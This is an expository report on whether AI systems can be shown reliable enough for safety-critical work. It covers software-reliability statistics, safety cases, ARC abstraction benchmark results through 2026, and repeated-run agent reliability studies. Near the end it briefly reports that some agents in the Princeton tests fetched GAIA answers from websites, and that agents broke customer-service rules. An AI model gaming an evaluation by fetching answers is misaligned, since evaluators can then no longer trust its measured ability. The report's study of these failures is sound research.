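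The conclusion applies only to systems that run continuously and must be extremely reliable. A system that acts rarely can go through many years' worth of demands in a short test, if someone can quickly tell whether each answer is right. A reactor protection system, which rarely has to act, is much closer to being testable than a flight-control computer, which runs continuously, even though both guard against disaster. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that one can usefully measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

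### How engineers make up the difference

Airliners still fly with critical software, partly because the well-known reliability targets have not covered software. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the aviation target excluded software faults. Adler and Klaes make the same point about IEC 61508, whose numerical targets cover only random hardware faults, such as a component wearing out. For software, the standard lists engineering measures for each integrity level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

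Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets that apply to everything around it. The exemption still matters for a fair comparison when people demand proof that a learned system will fail only once in a billion hours, because testing never established that rate for conventional flight software either.

Engineers instead rely on a combination of design and argument. Under the FAA's guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, designers should assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic. They add backup systems and isolate them from each other so that one fault does not spread. If designers cannot show that two failures are independent, the pair counts as a single failure. For mistakes in the design itself, the FAA relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting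 errors. The FAA began attaching probabilities to failures in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement.

The FAA's list of techniques also includes alerts and crew procedures, so the human operator has long been one of several safeguards. If the operator reliably prevented 90 percent of the accidents that a flight system would otherwise cause, the system could fail ten times as often without causing more accidents. The failure-free test would then shrink from 3 billion hours to 300 million, which is still too long for anyone to run.

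A safety case states what the developers claim about the system, gives the evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claims. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says claims must be explicit because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Unlike "The van is safe," the claim "The van stops before hitting a standing adult, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour" is specific enough for a critic to test.

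Safety cases do not remove uncertainty. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argued that people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty, so engineers should also treat their confidence in it formally. Past success with the same methods adds less confidence than one might expect. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a company's methods have produced nine good systems out of nine and we know nothing else about the company, it has about a 9 percent chance of failing to produce a good tenth system.

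Evidence gathered before a long test drive also affects how to interpret the results. In December 2025, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock had framed the problem unrealistically, because nobody develops a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road, and driving then adds to that confidence. If, to use an invented number, a developer's simulations and analysis justified as much confidence as 200 million failure-free miles, the cars would need only 75 million more. But someone would have to justify the 200 million, and the contributor accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove.

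### What learned systems weaken

Conventional safety engineering depends on assumptions that often fail for AI. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists a human operator who can take over, behaviour that is predictable enough to test, a well-defined setting, and a complete specification before the system goes into use. An automatic emergency brake already breaks the first assumption, because it has to act faster than a driver could.

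The lack of a specification is probably the most serious problem. A programmer can check a lift controller against a written rule that the lift must not move with its doors open. Nobody can write a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so the training examples have to serve as the specification. A reviewer can look through them for gaps, but they don't define what the network should do in cases that fall between the examples.

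Checking the program itself also becomes harder. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has some property, already struggles beyond several thousand lines of ordinary code, according to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). Modern neural networks have millions or billions of neurons. Testers of ordinary software also measure how many of its statements their tests have run, but counting the neurons that tests activate is a poor substitute, because a neuron has no clear meaning of its own.

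Engineers can sometimes argue that a small conventional program may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues thought this argument hopeless for learned models, because their failures are too easy to find. Adler and Klaes reported in 2022 that models for common classification tasks were wrong in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases. Even the lowest of these error rates was ten times the highest failure rate that the strictest integrity level allows. Models have improved since, and one misclassified image is not necessarily one failed demand, because a car's cameras take many pictures of the same pedestrian. But pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are so alike that a network that misclassifies one may well misclassify the next.

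Redundancy has a similar weakness. Two networks trained on much the same examples will probably make errors on the same hard cases, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A second network can help with random errors but may add little in a situation that neither set of examples covers. Radar, which detects solid objects by a different physical principle, is likely to be a better backup for a camera network than a second camera network.

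Conventional engineering carries over best to the parts of a system outside the learned component. A speed limiter or a mechanical stop works the same way whether a person wrote the software or a network learned it. Adler and Klaes point out that limiting a factory robot's speed and force makes it safer but also less useful. A robot that slows only when somebody is near would do more work, but it would have to recognise people reliably, so the safety of the whole system would again depend on perception.

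### What recent assurance work offers

Adler and Klaes concluded that engineers could not simply add a table of AI measures to the integrity levels. Nobody has established how effective the existing software measures are, so there is no standard for the new ones to match. They proposed instead that engineers argue for each system separately in an assurance case, a category that includes safety cases.

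Their example is a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier claims that the report is correct if certain assumptions hold. If the component uses an infrared camera, one assumption is that the worker's warmth shows through his clothing, so the factory may have to restrict what he wears. The manufacturer of the whole machine can then build its own safety case on the supplier's, checking that each component's assumptions hold. This exposes hidden assumptions, but it cannot ensure that anyone has thought of them all. For example, a robot designed for a yard full of pedestrians may avoid them well but misjudge a cyclist.

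Engineers have also had to broaden what they count as a failure. Older standards deal mainly with components that break or contain mistakes. ISO 21448, a newer standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as a camera system that sees poorly against a low sun. Bensalem and colleagues complained that such standards give only high-level principles and leave the concrete methods open to interpretation.

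Their own proposal is to seek a guarantee about a network's error rate instead of a proof that the network is perfect. They define generalisation error as the proportion of all possible inputs that the network gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. For a classifier that is either right or wrong, this equals the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in IEC 61508, provided that the weights match the real job.

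Suppose, as an invented example, that 99 percent of a classifier's inputs are familiar, and that it gets one in 100,000 of those wrong but 5 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of the errors come from unfamiliar inputs. Better abstraction could therefore reduce the rate a great deal. If the makers instead narrowed the domain until only one input in 10,000 was unfamiliar, the same network's error rate would fall to about 1 in 67,000, which is within the strictest range of the standard.

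Bensalem and colleagues proposed examining the network by itself, testing the complete system in simulation and on recorded data, and carrying the statistical guarantees from one level to the other. This was a research programme in 2023, and they wrote that existing methods could not deliver provable guarantees. A statistical guarantee also depends on knowing how often each kind of input occurs, which engineers are least likely to know for novel situations.

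### A system with perfect abstraction would face the same problem

Rueß and Burton distinguish dangers caused by a particular AI technique from dangers caused by the difficulty of the task. An open road is unpredictable whatever software is driving. Sensors miss things, and nobody can specify in advance the right response to every combination of weather, traffic and human behaviour. Better abstraction would help a system cope with these problems, but it would not supply information that the camera never recorded.

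The 3/r calculation does not depend on how a system reasons. A car that abstracted perfectly could still contain a programming error, so its makers would need about 275 million failure-free miles to show from driving alone that it causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. For catastrophic failures in aircraft, the figure would still be 3 billion hours.

A short driving test is enough for people because, in Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the examiner starts with strong beliefs justified by long experience with millions of similar drivers. Proof that an AI system forms concepts as people do might justify some of the same confidence in it, which would reduce the testing it needs. Its makers would first have to show that it does so in the rare situations where failure is fatal, and examples of these are hard to collect in large numbers.

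## Laboratory tests of abstraction and generalisation

Cummings's argument depends on the premise that current AI systems lack abstraction. Researchers have tested this premise directly, mostly with puzzles. The results have changed so much since she wrote in 2021 that whether the premise holds now depends on the year and the model.

### Familiar objects in odd poses

Much of the sceptics' early evidence came from image classifiers. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on 1.2 million photographs, on pictures made from detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects that a car might encounter, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. The network labelled 83 percent of the pictures correctly when the objects stood upright in ordinary views. When the researchers turned the objects to random angles and moved them to random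 positions, it labelled only 3 percent of the pictures correctly for a typical object.

That figure overstates the danger to a car, because many of the random poses, such as a bus hanging upside down, hardly ever occur on a road. The results for small turns are more worrying, because they show brittleness rather than trouble with novel situations. The researchers found cases where rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees changed a correct label into a wrong one.

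More than 99 percent of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers trained on the same photographs, and about 75 percent fooled an object detector trained on different ones. Adding odd poses to the training examples did not help much, because what a network learned from one bus did not carry over well to another. This is what one would expect from a system that stores views of buses without any general representation of how turning changes an object's appearance.

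The networks were usually less confident when they were wrong, so a cautious designer could have caught some of these errors. These networks date from 2018 or earlier. The experiment shows why sceptics doubted machine abstraction at the time, but it is weak evidence of how well cars' vision systems work in 2026.

### How an ARC puzzle works

A classifier's errors may come from poor perception rather than poor abstraction. In 2019, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test abstraction and as little else as possible. As *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) explains, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after some change, and must infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

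Their own set, ConceptARC, has easier puzzles built around single concepts such as "inside and outside". In one of them, each "before" grid contains several coloured objects at different heights, and the "after" grid is the same except that two objects are missing. The simplest rule that fits every demonstration is to remove the top and bottom objects. The solver has to work out this rule and apply it to a new grid, whatever the objects' shapes or colours.

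People see the puzzles as pictures, while models usually receive them as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. The choice of digits is arbitrary, so a rule that depends on one colour's digit being larger than another's has nothing to do with the puzzle.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first ARC competition, in 2020, solving about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles. The best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's o3 preview then scored 88 percent at its higher setting, on a different hidden set.

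ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. In May 2025, o3 solved 3 percent of them. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90 percent, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

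ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then win a series of harder levels.

The scoring rewards efficiency. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions for a level and the model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or a quarter of the credit. ARC Prize stops the attempt at five times the human count, where the credit would be 4 percent. A model can therefore complete some levels slowly and still get a low score.

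| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's official test |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize's official test |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own settings |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's official test |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

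ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An ordinary person might not be able to finish them all. ARC Prize also reported that on 96 percent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median player who completed the level, when run at its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter.

### Why one model has two scores

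A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In these games it shows the model each new screen, passes the model's action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record grows too long.

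The choice of harness made more difference to Astra's score than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent when the company kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material.

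A harness can also contain human insight. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0 on another game with or without it. Where the harness worked, people had done much of the abstracting. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, which is how he described OpenAI's.

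Memory settings contain no knowledge of the games, so much of Astra's shortfall at 62.7 percent probably came from forgetting rather than an inability to infer rules. The Standard figure is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the Provider Adapter figure is more useful for judging what a finished product could do, since anyone who deployed such a model would give it a memory of its earlier steps.

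### What produced the gains

Larger models trained on more text did not solve the original ARC puzzles from 2019. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answered straight away still did poorly on them as late as March 2026. Scores rose when systems began to do more work on each puzzle.

One technique is test-time training, in which the system briefly adjusts its weights using the demonstrations in the puzzle it is trying to solve. The system that scored 53.5 percent in 2024 used it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2. That team combined test-time training with many artificial puzzles and used a model that was small by current standards.

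The leading commercial models rely more on reasoning. They generate many intermediate steps before answering, so they can try a rule, reject it when it fails on the second demonstration, and try another. This at least partly answers Chollet's complaint that classic deep learning could not recombine its abstractions.

Astra got further when it could run code. In one maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools, so their test was different.

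Practice on similar puzzles probably explains part of the gain too. A company can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model would have few kinds of puzzle left to encounter. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with the first two ARC sets, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green, which is the correct ARC colour, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours.

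### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group has studied how models reach their answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC tests to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to state its rule as well as fill in the grid, then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the demonstrations, or wrong.

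In one puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude got the right answer with a different rule, which was to take the digits that appeared least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. That rule can fail on other rows. In an invented example, both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but if the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle digit is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

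When the puzzles were given as text, o3 filled in 76 percent of the grids correctly, about the same as people (73 percent). However, the rule it gave was unintended or wrong for about 27 percent of its correct grids. That share was about the same for Gemini, about 19 percent for Claude and about 7 percent for people.

The comparison somewhat favours people, who saw pictures and so had no digits to sort. The researchers also could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave for correct answers. The rule a model stated may differ from what it did, though the grid matched the rule in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked.

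The models scored much lower when they received images instead of text. At the same reasoning setting and without extra tools, o3 scored 77 percent on text and 6 percent on images. With image-processing tools it scored 29 percent on images, though it stated the intended rule in 40 percent of cases. It had often found the abstraction but could not produce the correct grid, partly because it misjudged the grid's size. For physical work, this weakness differs from the one sceptics usually describe, because better reasoning would not fix it. But o3 came out in 2025, and newer models may interpret images better.

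### Changing details that should not matter

Someone who understands a problem should still be able to solve it when an irrelevant detail changes. In 2023, one group found that GPT-3 matched people on analogies between strings of letters. Others then varied the problems in ways that made no difference to people, and the models' scores fell. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes GSM-Symbolic, an influential test from Mirzadeh and colleagues, as changing the surface details of school mathematics problems while keeping their mathematical structure. This test also exposed failures that the usual scores did not reveal.

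Mitchell's group replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with ten symbols, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, without otherwise changing the puzzles. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from about 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2, averaged over two runs. Familiarity with the digits evidently helped the model, but it cannot explain its whole score, because the model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols.

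The group's newer work, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested whether five models could use the same rule in several ways. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each had to write a program for a puzzle's rule, judge whether five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid. On 400 public ARC puzzles, the models filled in 63 to 89 percent of the ordinary test grids correctly, but passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles.

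Part of that drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. One that passed each test 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The researchers also report that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. When the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21 percent of the time. That figure is low almost by definition, because a right program and a wrong answer can hardly agree. It does rule out the explanation that the models were consistently following a slightly different rule of their own.

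On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen, each of the five models passed all five parts of the test on only 1 to 8 percent. The researchers report no human scores for this test and mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, so nobody knows how far below people the models are. GPT-5.4 was the best of the five at spotting plausible mistakes that people had made on these puzzles, but it still accepted 47 percent of those mistakes as correct, which matters for any job that involves checking somebody's work.

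*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a model that solves a puzzle once can solve it again with different grids. The researchers built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to eight open-weight models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids on 93 percent of puzzles but all ten on only 23 percent. The two figures would be the same if the model either had a puzzle's rule and applied it correctly to every grid, or lacked the rule and solved none.

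*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of reasoning system on the original ConceptARC. The system solved some but not all of the test grids for 52 of the 160 puzzles. Random variation between runs may account for some of these failures, but that would not make them less dangerous in a safety-critical job.

### Evidence from inside the models

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how a model represents puzzles internally. Each layer turns a puzzle into a long list of numbers, and the researchers measured how close the lists for different puzzles were. In the later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a puzzle's list was usually closer to those of puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to those of puzzles that needed a different one. This held in 73 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. When the researchers compared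 only puzzles that looked alike, the figure fell by less than two percentage points.

So the model had formed something like a general category of "moving an object", which covered puzzles with quite different rules and appearances. The researchers have not shown that the model uses such categories to find its answers, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that such models hold only memorised patterns.

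A second experiment in the same study, however, suggests that extra examples can make up for much of the missing abstraction when the set of rules is fixed. The researchers trained a tiny vision model from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it solved all ten test grids on 2 percent of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58 percent, more than twice the rate of the best large model, which had only three examples. Cummings described engineers taking a similar approach when they collect more data after each failure, but it works only where there are more examples to collect.

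### Acquired or trained for

The main evidence that the best systems have acquired abstraction is Astra's result on ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize keeps the games for its official scores private and designs them to differ from the public ones, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Trying actions at random would not have worked either, because ARC Prize rejected levels that this solved more than once in 10,000 attempts. Astra also learned from less experience than the median successful player needed, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence in 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the result a "meaningful step change".

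Some suspect that companies trained for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, whose format had been public for months. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Claude Opus 5 had improved much less on those games than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on this genre of puzzle, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

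Both accounts can be true. A model that has been trained on a million grid games may have learned general ideas about grid games, such as keys, barriers and moving enemies, and may combine them correctly in a game nobody has played before. In Chollet's terms, that would be broad generalisation but not extreme generalisation.

By late 2026, the claim that current AI systems lack abstraction needed qualification. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that they form abstractions but apply them unevenly, and less well as the material gets less familiar. Even that claim rests on tests of older or smaller models, because none of the studies by Mitchell's group or by Mondorf and colleagues tested Astra. Running the five-part test on Astra, with symbols in place of digits and people as a comparison, would do more to settle the question than another high score.

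The weaker claim may be enough for Cummings's argument, because a system that grasps a rule and then misapplies it still mishandles the situation. But the argument then depends on how often that happens, and the rate in a particular job cannot be worked out from puzzle scores.

### What puzzles leave out about physical work

Models taking ARC-AGI-3 are told that they are playing a game and should try to win, so it is clear from the start that there are rules to discover. On a road, the hard part is often noticing that something is unfamiliar. For instance, the Cruise car that hit an articulated bus simply acted on its wrong estimate.

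A player can also learn by making mistakes, and some of the games let the player undo the last move, but an anaesthetist cannot try a drug to see what it does and then take it back. The games do not advance while the model thinks, because ARC Prize made them turn-based to test reasoning without testing reflexes, whereas a driver may have only a second or two to react.

In the games, the model receives every cell exactly, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A self-driving car has to deal with glare, dirt on its sensors and people who change their minds. The classifier experiments of 2018 and o3's trouble with pictures of simple grids both concern visual perception, which the text version of a puzzle does not test.

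The training methods behind the gains may not transfer either. Practice on invented puzzles works because a program can check every answer. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A rare event on the road may have no recording to learn from and no agreed right answer. Simulators can fill some of the gap, but only with events that a person has thought of or a program has generated.

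The number of games is also far too small to establish the reliability that dangerous work requires. ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 semi-private games. By the 3/r rule for failure-free tests, even a perfect record would show with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail fewer than about 1 in 18 such games. To show that it met the strictest level of IEC 61508, a system would have to complete about 30,000 games without a failure, and the games would also have to resemble the job in question.

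## Repeated-run tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out tasks that take many steps. In most tests, an agent attempts each task once and is scored on accuracy, the share of tasks it completes. An accuracy of 90 percent could mean that the agent always fails the same tenth of the tasks, or that it fails one attempt in ten at every task. Engineers can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but failures that could happen on any task are much harder to plan for.

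Testers have to repeat each task to tell these cases apart. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University did this with 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They concluded that two years of rapid progress in capability had produced only small improvements in reliability. However, some kinds of reliability did improve a good deal, and part of the conclusion depends on how the researchers defined reliability.

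### How the Princeton group tested agents

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code. People typically answer more than 90 percent of them correctly. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works on an airline's service desk, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. A run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26.

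Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The group then varied the conditions. It had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. It injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the agent's tool calls. It also changed the format of the data, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules, such as opening an account without verifying the customer's identity.

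The group sorted its measurements into four dimensions. Consistency is how alike the five runs are. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. Predictability is how well its confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules with how serious those violations are. The group left safety out of its overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent.

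### The consistency formula

For a single task, the main measure of consistency is

Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. If the agent succeeds half the time, the score is 0. At 90 percent it is 0.8², or 0.64, and at 99 percent it is 0.98², or about 0.96. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an early version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

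An agent that fails 90 percent of the time also scores 0.64 for outcome consistency, because repeated failure counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completed 20.5 percent of the airline tasks but scored 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

On GAIA, the highest consistency score was 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The agent that scored 0.84 therefore got mixed results on between 17 and 25 percent of the questions, even though the questions did not change between runs.

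Such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of abstraction explains unreliability. An agent that completes a task in three of five identical runs presumably has whatever abstraction the task requires, unless it was lucky, so something else must explain the two failures. The group had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero where a model allowed it. Even then, tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the model can change a word, after which the runs diverge. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to go about a task.

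### What improved and what hardly did

The Tracker's scores for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents, averaged over both sets of tasks, show how uneven progress was.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
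| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A score of 0.36 means the two were 64 percentage points apart on average, and a score of 0.80 means 20 points. Newer models, particularly Anthropic's, are much less overconfident than older ones.

Discrimination is the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best of the 15 agents scored 0.75, but the most accurate one was barely better than chance. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

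The newest models also break far fewer rules. Their most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. These rules concern customer service rather than physical danger.

Most agents coped well with timeouts and reformatted data, though the group acknowledges that it tested only a small selection of the changes agents meet in practice. Rewording caused more trouble. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA lost 23 percent of its accuracy when the group rephrased the questions without changing their meaning. But most leading models lost little accuracy on the reworded airline tasks, where only a few actions are valid and a slight misreading can do less damage. A narrow operating domain may therefore reduce brittleness to rewording more than brittleness to stickers on a stop sign.

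A newer model can also be less reliable than the one it replaces. Toloka, a data company that publishes its own evaluations, ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same tasks with the same visible settings. GPT-5.6 had a lower ordinary pass rate and also did worse over repeated runs. The company tested the two models at different times, so it could not rule out hidden changes in the service.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

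The Princeton group designed its overall score to be independent of accuracy. On GAIA, an agent with 25.7 percent accuracy and another with 76.2 percent both scored 0.82 for reliability. The more accurate agent is far better for anyone who depends on the result, because it fails less than a third as often. Failures fell a great deal over the two years, and the group's headline finding does not contradict this. It means that the agents did not become much better at repeating their successes or at signalling which tasks they were about to fail.

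Models may not become reliable just by becoming more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that testers keep writing harder tasks as models improve.

The consistency formula implies that an agent that succeeds in 99 percent of its runs has an average outcome consistency of at least 0.96, however its failures are spread over the tasks. A capable enough agent is therefore also consistent. It may not be robust, because an agent that answers 99 percent of one set of questions correctly may do much worse when somebody rewords them. It may also lack discrimination, because an agent that fails once in 100 runs may give no sign of which run will fail, and in a safety-critical job that failure can injure someone.

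The group lists several limits to its evidence. It used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each. A language model judged the safety results, and the choice of measures was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. In earlier runs, some agents went straight to websites that host the GAIA answers, until the group blocked the sites it knew of.

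### Small error rates over many steps

In a job with many steps, each step must be far more reliable than the target for the whole job. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
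| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with a success rate of 99 percent per step looks dependable in a ten-step demonstration but fails most hundred-step jobs. The chance of failure also accumulates when an agent repeats a whole task. An agent that succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but will succeed in all five only 33 percent of the time.

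Agents can do better than this by noticing and repairing their errors. If an agent with a success rate of 99 percent per step repairs nine of every ten errors, its effective rate rises to 99.9 percent, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

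Mistakes are easier to fix in software than in air traffic control, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, while a controller who has sent two aircraft towards each other may have only seconds to notice.

### METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80 percent horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five.

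In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth as long. METR changed its method in March, which lowered the 50 percent figure to about 12 hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argued that requiring more reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

In a January note on the limits of these figures, METR (2026) warned that a 50 percent horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98 percent, particularly when failure has serious consequences and the result is hard to check. METR added that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

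Extending the curve through Opus 4.6's two February figures gives a horizon of about half a minute at 98 percent success. This is only an extrapolation, and even the 80 percent horizons are less solid than they look. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all of a model's results, so an improvement on the hardest tasks can lower the model's 80 percent horizon. In an online discussion, Adams quotes a comment that calls these horizons "kind of fake" for that reason. Long tasks are also scarce, with only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's updated test taking a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

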